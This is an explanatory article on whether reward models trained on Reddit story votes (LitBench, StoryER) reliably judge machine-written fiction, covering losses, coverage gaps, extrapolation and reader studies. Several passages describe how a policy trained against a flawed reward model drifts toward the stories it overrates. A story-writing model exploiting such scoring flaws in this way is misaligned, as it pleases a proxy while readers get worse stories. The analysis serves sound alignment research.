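# Do reward models trained on votes for human-written stories judge machine-written fiction reliably?

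## How votes on human stories become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a text, or picks the better of two, as a substitute for human judgement. Developers of language models use reward models where nobody can check an answer mechanically, as with fiction, where one premise can lead to any number of good stories. Paying people to read every draft is expensive, so researchers have turned to judgements that readers have already made for their own reasons. The Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts has a large supply of these for short fiction. One user posts a premise, others answer it with stories, and readers vote on the stories.

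A model trained on those votes learns which human-written stories Reddit's readers liked. Developers then use it to score stories written by language models. A developer might ask a language model for sixteen stories about a lighthouse keeper and keep the one the reward model scores highest, or train the language model to write stories that score higher. No reader voted on these stories, or on anything written the way a language model writes. Few studies have directly measured whether the scores still predict what readers would think of them.

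### From votes to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two stories written for the same prompt, one of them labelled as preferred. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that the chance of item i beating item j is

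P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Writing each strength as p = e^r gives every item a score r that can be any number, positive or negative. The formula then becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number for a whole story, and adjust the weights until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing, over all the pairs, the loss

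−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model scores the preferred story 1.2 and the other 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model gives the preferred story a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, of winning, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, that probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. A gap of 3 in the right direction reduces the loss to 0.05. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus the probability the model gave the winner, which is 0.73 for the wrongly ranked pair and 0.27 for the correctly ranked pair with a gap of 1. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs the model ranks wrongly and very little for pairs it already separates well.

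The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change it, so a score of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The loss also does not account for the margin of a vote, so 14 votes against 10 and 2,000 votes against 10 produce the same label. Some developers have added a term for the strength of the preference. Lambert reports that Meta did so for its Llama 2 models and dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

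A generative reward model reads the prompt and both stories and, instead of giving a score, writes a verdict, "A" or "B", sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Developers train it like any other language model, by making the correct letter more likely. The verdict can depend on which story came first, so careful researchers shuffle the order or run every pair both ways. A general-purpose language model can also judge stories without any training on votes, given only instructions on what to look for.

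### What developers do with the verdicts

The model that writes the stories is called the policy. A developer can use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n stories for a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes stories, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring stories more likely. This process repeats over many rounds. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, because the score only approximates what they want.

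Online DPO (direct preference optimization) is a related method that needs only choices between two stories. The policy writes a new pair of stories for each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models this way, using judges whose preferences derive from Reddit votes.

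### LitBench

The votes in that study came from LitBench, a public dataset and benchmark from Stanford University. The final paper, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026 at the EACL conference on computational linguistics, following a July 2025 preprint (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025). *StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) had already paired stories with at least 50 upvotes against stories with none, and its model ranked 73.93% of held-out human pairs correctly.

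Raw votes are a poor guide to quality, and most of the work in LitBench went into deciding which votes to believe. The forum holds more than a million stories, so Fein and colleagues could afford to throw most of them away. They dropped every story with fewer than 10 upvotes, where a handful of readers could swing the result, along with stories under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Then they formed pairs under three further conditions:

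- The vote counts had to differ by at least 25%, measured against the winner's count. With a floor of 10 votes for the loser, the lowest count that clears this bar is 14, and 14 is indeed the minimum among the winners.
- The winner had to be the later of the two stories. An early reply to a prompt has longer to collect votes, so a story that wins despite a late start cannot owe the win to its head start.
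- Length had to balance out. In the pairs that survived the first two conditions, the winner was the longer story 65.25% of the time, and a model could have done fairly well by counting words. The team sorted the pairs by length difference into 100 bins and pruned them until winners were longer and shorter in equal proportion.

The remaining data formed a training set of 43,827 pairs, drawn from 50,309 stories, and a test set of 2,480 pairs, drawn from 3,543 stories that average 550 words.

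To test whether the filtering justified the loss of data, the team trained one-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry models on less filtered collections. One collection of 395,000 pairs ignored posting times, and accuracy on the LitBench test set levelled off at 65%. Another, of 1.03 million pairs, accounted for posting times but left lengths unbalanced. Accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model usually scored the longer story higher. Both models were less accurate than one trained on the much smaller filtered set. Some of that advantage may come from the test pairs having gone through the same filters as the training pairs, though favouring stories for their length hardly seems like literary judgement.

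In their preprint, Fein and colleagues also separate the two sets by date. The training stories all predate 2023, with most from between 2014 and 2022, and the test stories all date from after 2 January 2023. This split keeps test stories out of the training data. It also means that almost all the training stories are older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The labels record how readers ranked human-written stories against each other when a forum like this one had almost no fluent machine-written prose.

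### What the votes measure

A vote-derived label is weaker evidence of preference than a direct comparison, because no reader was asked to choose between the two stories. Raychev and colleagues stress that the preference is implicit, since different people voted at different times and may have read only one of the stories. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, social dynamics, the hour of posting and an author's reputation can all affect the count. They add in their preprint that Reddit's users reportedly skew male and educated, so the votes reflect the tastes of a particular group of readers.

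The votes still carry some information about the writing. The Stanford team read 50 pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or wordplay, while many losers felt dry or confusing. Some losing stories had grammatical errors or were incoherent, but this was not typical, which fits the 10-vote minimum, since even the losing stories had pleased some readers.

In a more formal analysis, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks text down into a few nameable features, and predicted the winner from those features alone. The predictions were right for 61.2% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Stories with detailed inner thoughts or self-referential storytelling tended to win, while those with sustained first-person narration or long stretches of world-building tended to lose. These are recognizable matters of craft and taste,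 but at 61% accuracy, the named features don't explain much of what the full reward models pick up.

### Accuracy on human stories

Static accuracy is the share of pairs in a fixed test set where a model's choice matches the label. Fein and colleagues measured it for their trained models and for a range of untrained judges.

| Judge | Trained on LitBench votes | Static accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Bradley-Terry | yes | 78% |
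| Qwen 7B, generative, verdict only | yes | 78% |
| Generative, with written reasoning | yes | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 58% |

Training on the votes raised the eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 58%, not far above chance, to 78%, ahead of far larger commercial systems. With 2,480 pairs, sampling error is about two points either way, or somewhat more because many stories appear in several pairs, so the five-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is unlikely to be luck. The judges not trained on the votes are models from 2024 and early 2025, and the lead may not hold against current ones. Training a judge to write out its reasons first, using explanations that GPT-4.1 had generated, made it worse.

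A bigger model has not changed accuracy much. Raychev and colleagues trained a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 LitBench pairs and reached 79% on 1,000 held-out pairs. The test pairs and the procedure differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but labels this noisy may well keep accuracy from rising far above 80%.

LitBench is still in use. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on reward models that learn from human critiques, includes it in both training and testing, with each of the 2,480 test pairs judged in both orders.

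### Three tests of transfer

All of these figures concern human-written stories. The claim that a vote-trained reward model "transfers" to machine-written fiction can mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

Best-of-n selection depends almost entirely on whether the reward model ranks stories from language models in the order readers would. Fein and colleagues ran a small reader study of this kind of ranking. They also scored their model on edited drafts that were largely machine-written, and its accuracy there was mostly close to chance.

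A reward model's choice between a human story and a machine story matters to anyone who wants to know whether a generator has caught up with human writers, or who filters a pool containing both. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *StoryAlign* that existing reward models tend to favour the machine's story.

When a policy is trained against a reward model, each training step moves the policy's weights towards whatever scores well, so the stories being judged change during training. Raychev and colleagues treat agreement on pairs of human stories and agreement on the policy's changing output as separate measurements, and do not infer one from the other.

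A reward model can rank machine stories correctly and still misjudge them against human stories, or the reverse. Suppose its score is a story's true appeal to readers plus an undeserved bonus of 2 for smooth, machine-like prose. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the bonus cancels out between machine stories and their ranking is perfect. But a machine story with an appeal of 0.5 would score 2.5 and beat a human story with an appeal of 1.5. By contrast, a model that only detected machine prose and marked it down would choose well between human and machine stories, for readers who prefer the human ones, but would order the machine stories at random.

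Training a policy against a reward model creates a problem that no fixed set of stories can reveal, because the policy changes what it writes in response to the score. Suppose the reward model overrates endings in which the narrator turns out to have been dead all along. If two in a hundred ordinary drafts end that way, the flaw barely affects accuracy on ordinary drafts, whether people or machines wrote them. But under reinforcement learning those drafts keep getting high scores, so the policy writes more of them, and before long a large share of the stories the reward model has to judge are ones it judges badly.

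A successful training run is also limited evidence that a reward model judges machine-written fiction reliably. For the policy to improve, the reward model only has to be right more often than not about the stories the policy writes during that run. It could still misrank stories from a different generator, or rank the policy's stories above better ones by people.

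## Why predicting votes on human stories may not carry over to machine prose

A reward model learns from the differences between the two stories in each training pair. Anything the stories have in common drops out of the loss, even if it might matter to readers of another kind of text. If people wrote every story in the data, both stories in a pair could lack many of the traits peculiar to machine prose, so the model would not learn how to score those traits.

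### What the gradient leaves out

The argument is easiest to follow with a reward model that scores a story as a weighted sum of its traits:

r(story) = w · φ(story)

Here φ(story) is a list of numbers, one for each trait, such as how witty the story is or how many stock phrases it contains, and w is a list of weights. A real Bradley-Terry reward model ends in a layer that computes this kind of sum, though its traits are thousands of unlabelled numbers from the language model underneath, known as the backbone. With this reward in the loss, each training pair changes the weights by an amount proportional to

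(1 − p) × (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

where p is the probability the model already gave the winner. If both stories have the same value for a trait, the difference is zero and the weight for that trait does not move. If this happens in nearly every pair, the weight finishes training close to where it started.

A reward model learns a trait's weight less accurately when few training pairs differ in that trait. Suppose the stories in every human pair differ by one unit of wit, with a true weight of 1, but only one pair in 1,000 differs by a stock phrase, with a true weight of −0.3. If both weights start at zero, the average pair at first raises the wit weight by 0.23 and lowers the stock-phrase weight by 0.00006, nearly 4,000 times less. A large dataset can only partly make up for such a weak signal. In a training set the size of LitBench's, one pair in 1,000 comes to 44 pairs, and even an ideal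 estimate of the stock-phrase weight would have a standard error of about 0.3, as large as the weight itself. At one pair in 100, the standard error would be about 0.1, and a careful statistician could detect the effect. A neural network that goes through the data once or twice and has to separate thousands of correlated traits is unlikely to do as well.

Suppose, then, that readers' enjoyment of a story equals its wit minus 0.3 for each stock phrase, and that the reward model has learned to score wit alone. On most human pairs nobody could tell the difference. If one story has a wit of 0.9, the other has 0.2 and neither contains a stock phrase, readers and reward model both favour the wittier one with probability σ(0.7), or 0.67. Now a language model writes two stories for the same prompt:

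| Story | Wit | Stock phrases | Readers' enjoyment | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Readers choose B over A with probability σ(1.4), or 0.80. The reward model scores A slightly higher and assigns it a probability of σ(0.1), or 0.52, of being chosen, so best-of-n selection would keep A. A test set of human pairs would not reveal this error, because the frequency of stock phrases hardly varies there either.

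Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a general version of this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They fit a linear reward to n comparisons and show that the error in its weights shrinks as n grows. But their measure of error weights each direction by how much the two responses in the training pairs differed along it. If they never differed in some direction, the guarantee holds however wrong the reward's weight is there. In one of their examples, two responses have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is 1 for both, so no number of comparisons between them can reveal its weight. Human authorship is, for practical purposes, such a feature in LitBench's training data.

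Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible responses in which always picking the top-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons the reward model is fitted to. A more cautious method, which lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, approaches the best choice as the number of comparisons grows. The failure therefore comes from poor coverage, and collecting more of the same pairs would not fix it.

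*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls the traits that vary within a dataset's pairs its "measurable" preferences, and the traits that predict the winner its "expressed" preferences. If both responses in every pair share the same values, secular or traditional, the data cannot show which values people prefer. The measurable preferences depend heavily on where the responses come from. Annotators received the same instruction for two of the datasets in the paper, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in topic and content. LitBench's stories come from human writers on Reddit, so its pairs can differ only in the ways those writers differ.

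### Where the untrained weights come from

For preferences that the votes barely affect, a generative reward model starts with the answers the original language model would have given. In a Bradley-Terry model, the new final layer starts with largely arbitrary values, but its input features come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show how long such a starting point can survive. They had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Google's Gemma leaned towards words about relationships, such as "love", and models built on Meta's Llama towards words about individual achievement and freedom. The team then trained its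 own reward models on Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed for about the first third of training but never closed. The Gemma and Llama models converged only with roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then models built on Alibaba's Qwen differed from both.

LitBench has fewer than half that many training pairs. The comparison is loose, since Christian and colleagues studied one-word answers rather than short stories and used a light form of fine-tuning on small models, whereas the LitBench team adjusted all the weights of its Bradley-Terry models. Still, Christian and colleagues' explanation of the bias may be relevant to fiction. They traced it to the probabilities that the original language models gave the words, with Llama giving more to "freedom" and Gemma more to "love". If something similar holds for prose, an untrained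 weight on stock phrases might be positive rather than neutral, because language models give those phrases high probability.

Weights in a real network can also change without supporting evidence, because training changes the backbone's features along with the final layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) shows this for a simplified network. Training changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data. Features for other directions stay the same, but the final layer that uses them changes to suit the familiar ones. A trait absent from the training stories can therefore affect the score differently after training, by accident, and errors can be large on unfamiliar text even when they are small on familiar text. Raychev and colleagues raise a different possibility, so far untested, that fine-tuned judges fall back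 on their original models' preferences when a policy's output no longer resembles the training stories.

### The traits that predict a LitBench win

Fein and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to identify some of the traits for which the votes did supply a signal, following a method from Movva and colleagues. An embedding model turns each story into 1,536 numbers that reflect its content. Within each pair, the analyst subtracts one story's numbers from the other's. The autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to correspond to one recognizable contrast. A language model then describes each contrast in words, using pairs where the feature is strongly active. Movva and colleagues test each description by having a second language model apply it to 300 held-out pairs, and they discard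 it if the results don't match the feature's activity. A linear classifier then predicts the winner from the features, and its coefficients show which contrasts are associated with winning.

Fein and colleagues report ten representative features:

| Trait | Coefficient | Share of pairs where active |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed inner thoughts and emotional self-reflection | +0.178 | 27% |
| Self-referential storytelling, such as breaking the fourth wall | +0.157 | 11% |
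| Dialogue with wit, irony or dark humour | +0.139 | 12% |
| Warm portrayal of close family | +0.107 | 26% |
| Reflection on the personal impact of strange events | +0.086 | 9% |
| Vivid pain, illness or death | −0.054 | 4% |
| Abrupt shift from despair to hope | −0.073 | 5% |
| Dialogue-heavy exposition with little narrative grounding | −0.074 | 11% |
| Extended world-building or lore | −0.084 | 11% |
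| Sustained first-person focus on the narrator's perspective | −0.288 | 27% |

Movva and colleagues standardize their features before fitting, so a coefficient of 0.178 would multiply a story's odds of winning by 1.19 for each standard deviation of the trait, and one of −0.288 would multiply them by 0.75. The classifier weighs all the features together, so the coefficients do not describe each trait in isolation. Introspection has the largest positive coefficient and first-person focus has the largest negative one, although many stories presumably have both. The features correlate with winning but may not cause it, and a reward model can learn a correlate as easily as a cause.

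At 61.2% accuracy, the classifier achieves 40% of the full reward model's improvement over guessing. Across seven other preference datasets, mostly of chatbot responses, the features that Movva and colleagues found recovered an average of 67% of a trained reward model's improvement, by a somewhat different measure. Any short list of nameable traits may therefore miss more of what predicts votes on fiction. Some of what it misses could be plotting and timing, which an embedding of a whole story captures poorly and which should matter in machine stories too. Some could be habits of Reddit's human writers that don't appear in machine prose.

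None of the ten traits concerns stock phrasing, recurring names or repeated imagery. The gradient argument predicts this absence, but the absence is weak evidence for the argument, because an autoencoder with only 32 features for a whole corpus would probably not have a feature for a rare trait anyway.

### Weak stories are missing from the data

LitBench's ten-vote minimum removed many weak stories. The losing stories that remain are generally fluent and coherent, as are the winners in most pairs, so a model gets little training in penalizing grammatical errors and incoherence. StoryER's losing stories had no upvotes and probably include more incompetent prose. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format and miss subtler qualities.

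The ten-vote minimum may also distort what a model learns from clumsy stories that met it. A story with awkward grammar needed some other strength to get that many votes, perhaps a very funny premise. If the model cannot fully measure that strength, it will learn to treat awkward grammar as harmless, or even as a good sign.

LitBench balanced its story pairs by length, which kept long and short stories in the data and removed only the link between length and winning. A model can learn from these pairs that length does not matter. It learns very little from them about fluency, so its judgement of fluency depends mostly on the backbone. This may be harmless when the model chooses between two machine stories, because current language models rarely write ungrammatical sentences. It could matter more in reinforcement learning, if the policy starts to produce text that is broken in ways no popular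 Reddit story was.

### Extrapolation

The weight a reward model gives a feature can be right for human stories but wrong outside their range. In LitBench, introspection is a mild advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that human stories contain between zero and two introspective passages, and that readers' enjoyment of a story with x such passages is 0.6x − 0.1x², which peaks at three passages and then falls. The line 0.4x stays within 0.1 of that curve over the human range, so a linear reward model would predict votes on human stories well.

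A language model that has learned the habit might write eight such passages. The reward model scores that story 3.2, compared with 0.8 for a story with two, so it predicts that readers will prefer the story with eight with probability σ(2.4), or 0.92. Readers' enjoyment is actually −1.6 for eight passages and 0.8 for two, so the true probability is 0.08. A neural network's scores need not continue in a straight line, but the human pairs do not determine what scores it gives instead.

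The same problem can arise with combinations of traits. Each trait in a machine story might fall within the human range even though no human writer in the data combined them that way. For example, the story might have polished sentences throughout but no events.

### Signs of who wrote the text

A reward model's scores might also depend on signs that a machine wrote a story, whatever the story's merits. The closest evidence that training on human text can have this effect comes from search engines. Neural retrievers, which rank passages by relevance to a query, often place a machine-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning.

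*Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes this to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. On this account, retrievers learned to associate low perplexity with relevance when they were trained on entirely human-written collections. This had little visible effect while all documents were human-written, but machine text has distinctly lower perplexity, so the retrievers ranked it higher once it became common.

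*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces neural retrievers' preference for machine text to their training labels. Passages that annotators marked as relevant differ from the rest in fluency and in how specific their vocabulary is, and machine text differs from human text in similar ways. The same networks favoured machine text more strongly after fine-tuning on these labels than before.

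There is less agreement about which trait causes the bias. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning shapes the bias, but its results contradict the perplexity explanation. The researchers measured how predictable each passage was to the retriever itself and found that the more predictable of two equivalent passages did not consistently receive the higher relevance score.

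Training on story votes could bias a reward model for or against machine prose. The model may come to favour machine prose if winning stories are slightly smoother than losing ones, or mark it down if winners are more surprising, as LitBench's twists and wordplay suggest. The weak signal on fluency makes a bias towards machine prose less likely here than in search, but the backbone may add its own bias. Models can easily pick up signs of authorship. When Xia and colleagues trained a model directly on pairs of human and machine stories, it converged quickly and performed poorly, which they attributed to the gap in quality and to surface differences.

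### The case for transfer

The stock-phrase example assumes that votes can teach a reward model about a trait only if that exact trait differs between the stories in a pair. But a modern backbone was trained on a vast amount of text, including every kind of stale prose, and may represent staleness as a single feature. Human writers have their own clichés, and the losing stories that LitBench describes as dry presumably contain some. Votes against those stories would train the reward model's weight on the staleness feature, and that weight would then also apply to machine clichés that no Reddit writer ever used.

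To apply this assumption to the earlier example, suppose each stock phrase lowers a "freshness" feature by 0.2, and the reward model has learned from human pairs to give freshness a weight of 1. Story A's five stock phrases then lower its reward from 0.6 to −0.4. Story B stays at 0.5, so the model predicts that it wins with probability σ(0.9), or 0.71, which is close to the readers' 0.80, even though the model's training data still contains no machine clichés. The disagreement is therefore about how much the backbone's features for machine prose overlap with those that vary between human stories.

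Readers might also value plot or surprise in both human and machine stories. A reader who enjoys an unexpected ending has no obvious reason to enjoy it less because a machine wrote it. Fein and colleagues cite psychological research in which expert readers largely agreed when ranking prose and poetry, so at least some literary judgement is consistent enough for a model to learn.

This optimistic case has two weak points. First, a reward model whose backbone can detect stock prose won't necessarily score it lower. Second, readers' tastes depend on the setting. Movva and colleagues found that a flippant joke made a reply more likely to win among Reddit's users but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset of ratings for a chatbot assistant. That work concerned answers to questions, where a joke can get in the way, but it suggests that a weight learned from one audience may even have the wrong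 sign for another.

### An experiment to separate the two views

The most direct test would change one trait at a time. Researchers could have an editor replace the stock phrases in machine stories without changing the plot or jokes, then ask readers to choose between the versions. In the original example, removing five stock phrases raises readers' enjoyment by 1.5, so they would choose the edited version 82% of the time. A reward model that scores only wit would pick it about half the time. A model that had learned to penalize stale prose in general would usually pick the edited version, as readers would. Fifty pairs would be enough to distinguish these outcomes, since the sampling error would be about seven percentage points.

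The researchers could run the backbone without fine-tuning as a judge on the same pairs to find out how much of any such dislike came from the votes. Raychev and colleagues propose a similar test, comparing their 32-billion-parameter judge with its original model on human pairs and on pairs from early and late in a policy's training. They note that agreement between the two judges would still not show which stories people prefer.

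Overall accuracy is harder to test fairly, because two stories from the same language model may be closer in quality than two from different people. Readers might split 55 to 45 on such a pair, and any judge would do worse on it. Fein and colleagues' near-chance results on largely machine-written drafts are hard to interpret, partly for this reason and partly because those benchmarks changed the task as well as the author. A fair comparison would have one panel of readers judge pairs of human stories and pairs of machine stories, then match the pairs by how evenly the panel split. If the reward model agreed with the majority equally often on both kinds, its judgement would have carried over, at least for that generator and those readers. If it did clearly worse on the machine pairs, harder choices could not explain the difference.

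## Ranking machine-written stories: agreement with readers

No published study has run that matched experiment. Two studies, StoryER (Chen et al., 2022) and LitBench (Fein et al., 2025), compared a vote-trained model's scores with readers' judgments of machine-written stories, and both found some agreement. StoryER's results are now mostly of historical interest because its story generators were so weak, but they include tests that nobody has repeated with better generators.

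### StoryER

StoryER's pairs, with 50 or more upvotes against none, offer a much starker contrast than LitBench's minimum of 14 against 10. Chen and colleagues had 116,971 of them, and no prompt appeared in both training and testing. Their model gives each story a score between 0 and 1 and learns from a margin ranking loss:

max(0, s_low − s_high + 0.3)

If the popular story scores 0.7 and the unpopular one 0.5, the loss is 0.1. Once the gap reaches 0.3, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect, whereas a Bradley-Terry loss always pushes the scores a little further apart. The model also trained on crowd workers' ratings and comments about things like endings and characters, so votes were not its only training data. Training on votes alone gave 71.1% accuracy on pairs of human-written stories, and adding the ratings and comments raised that to 73.9%.

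The team then compared the scores with readers' ratings on four sets of 200 stories. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the model and readers put the stories in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The last column is for a second version of the model, also trained on deliberately broken stories.

| Test set | Original model | Also trained on broken stories |
|---|---|---|
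| Human stories from r/WritingPrompts | 0.583 | 0.525 |
| Human stories from r/shortscarystories | 0.578 | 0.508 |
| Machine stories chosen to be coherent | 0.343 | 0.266 |
| Coherence test | 0.194 | 0.747 |

Eight crowd workers rated each story in the r/WritingPrompts set from 1 to 5. They gave the popular stories higher ratings on average, which supports using votes as a measure of preference. The machine stories came from two small generators, one trained on popular stories and the other on unpopular ones. Chen and colleagues generated 400 stories and kept those that annotators mistook for human work, since these had no serious coherence problems.

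The correlation of 0.343 shows that some of the model's ability to predict readers' preferences carried over to machine-written stories. With 200 stories, sampling error alone would put the true value between about 0.21 and 0.46, which is clearly above zero and clearly below the results for human stories. It is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from machine authorship. The human set combined popular stories with ignored ones, and the team kept those on which raters agreed most. The machine stories probably varied less in quality, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even when the model judges equally well. If the model's scores varied half as widely among the machine stories, with all else equal, a correlation of 0.58 would fall to 0.34. The average scores suggest that this is realistic, since popular and unpopular human stories differed by 0.35, but stories from the two generators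 by only 0.11.

Disagreement among readers also limits how closely any model's scores can correlate with their ratings. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a study of machine-retold stories, found a correlation of 0.40 between an average annotator and the median of the other two. StoryER was compared with the average of eight ratings, which is less noisy and so easier to predict. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a collection of 1,056 machine stories written for r/WritingPrompts premises, in which the reliability of three raters' average ranged from 0.29 to 0.56. With eight such raters per story, even a perfect judge of readers' shared opinion would reach a correlation of only about 0.7 to 0.9. Noisy ratings therefore explain part of StoryER's shortfall on machine stories, but not most of it.

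### A blind spot and its repair

The coherence test used ratings from *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation* (2021), in which five crowd workers judged how plausible each text was. The machine-written texts came from GPT-2, a 2019 model whose output was often contradictory or repetitive. StoryER's correlation with the ratings was 0.194, far below the 0.729 of a detector built to judge coherence, though that detector came from the same paper as the ratings. Chen and colleagues attribute StoryER's low correlation to its human-written training stories, which rarely had such faults.

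Perplexity, a baseline of theirs that measures how hard text is to predict, had a correlation of +0.409 with readers' ratings of human scary stories but −0.698 with the coherence ratings of machine-written text. The two groups of raters answered different questions, which accounts for some of the reversal. Still, a reward model that had learned from human stories to favour surprise could badly misjudge text that is surprising because it makes no sense.

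To correct this weakness, Chen and colleagues added stories broken by rule-based edits and altered plots. A second loss term trained the model to score unpopular human stories above broken ones by the same margin of 0.3. The correlation on the coherence test rose to 0.747, slightly above the specialized detector's. But accuracy on human pairs fell from 73.9% to 70.4%, and the correlations on all three preference sets also fell. The drop on machine stories, from 0.343 to 0.266, could be due to chance, since the set has only 200 stories.

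The average scores by source show more of what changed:

| Source | Original model | Also trained on broken stories |
|---|---|---|
| Popular r/WritingPrompts stories | 0.692 | 0.884 |
| Unpopular r/WritingPrompts stories | 0.347 | 0.655 |
| Generator trained on popular stories | 0.409 | 0.290 |
| Generator trained on unpopular stories | 0.297 | 0.290 |
| Broken stories, altered plots | 0.319 | 0.027 |
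| Broken stories, rule-based edits | 0.244 | 0.019 |
| Children's books | 0.318 | 0.476 |
| BookCorpus, mostly self-published novels | 0.285 | 0.416 |
| Fairy tales | 0.233 | 0.482 |

The original model scored stories with deliberately broken plots (0.319) above published books (0.285). This is understandable, because the loss compared only stories written for the same prompt, and Chen and colleagues warn that scores for unrelated stories are unpredictable. They suggest that readers judge other styles of writing by different criteria. It is more worrying that the stories with broken plots averaged only 0.03 below unpopular but intact stories from the same forum.

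The repair removed that problem but introduced another. The original model gave higher scores to the generator trained on popular stories, as it should. After the repair, both generators averaged 0.290, while human stories of every kind scored higher than before. The model had apparently learned to give machine text in general lower scores, so its averages no longer distinguished a better generator from a worse one. Adding examples of one machine fault can therefore correct how a reward model scores that fault while making the model less useful for comparing machine stories.

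### The LitBench reader study

By 2025, incoherence was no longer the main problem with machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, write stories for 40 prompts from LitBench. Their best Bradley-Terry model, which had 78% static accuracy, ranked the stories for each prompt, and readers compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. The paper's wording implies 64 stories per prompt, or 2,560 in total. If 64 were the total, there would not be enough stories for every prompt to have both a top-ranked and a bottom-ranked one.

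The readers were 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain, who had to pass a comprehension check. Between 10 and 13 of them judged each pair, and they chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. In their preprint, Fein and colleagues reported 57% for the top-ranked story and 41% for the other, and did not account for the remaining 2%.

The paper does not give the number of stories from each generator. If GPT-4.1 wrote most of the top-ranked stories and GPT-4o most of the bottom-ranked ones, the readers' choices partly reflect which generator they liked better. A reward model could do well on such pairs without being able to rank several drafts from one generator, as best-of-n selection requires.

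The preprint also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on pairs of human-written stories, performed at chance in this study. If Claude judged the same pairs, the comparison favoured the LitBench model, because the pairs were selected for the largest differences in that model's scores. Claude may have rated the two stories in each pair almost equally. A fairer test would also have shown readers the stories Claude rated best and worst.

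### How precise is 56.4%?

Forty pairs with 10 to 13 readers each give about 460 judgements. If the judgements were all independent, the standard error would be 2.3 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval would be 52% to 61%. Chance alone would then produce a result this far from 50% in fewer than one in a hundred studies.

The judgements are not independent, however. Suppose one top-ranked story has a wonderful last line. Most of the dozen people who read that pair will choose it, but together they provide evidence about only one of the reward model's rankings. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

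1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of readers per pair, here about 11.5, and ρ is the correlation between the choices of two people who read the same pair. At ρ = 0, every judgement counts in full. At ρ = 1, everyone who reads a pair agrees, and the study has only 40 observations.

Fein and colleagues do not report how much their readers agreed with each other, but figures from another study can serve as a rough substitute. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated general readers and 28 readers with creative-writing training compared human and machine excerpts. Agreement beyond chance on writing quality was 0.08 among the general readers and 0.41 among the trained ones. For a choice between two texts, this measure is close to ρ.

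| Assumed ρ | Equivalent independent judgements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 52% to 61% |
| 0.08, as for general readers | 250 | 50% to 63% |
| 0.41, as for trained readers | 87 | 46% to 67% |
| 1 | 40 | 41% to 72% |

Crowd workers probably resemble the general readers more, so 50% to 63% is a sensible estimate. Each person also judged about ten pairs, which would widen the interval a little. With the raw data, Fein and colleagues could repeatedly draw whole prompts at random and recalculate the result, instead of borrowing a value of ρ. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of language models as judges of very short stories, does this because stories written for the same prompt are not independent.

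### Best against worst

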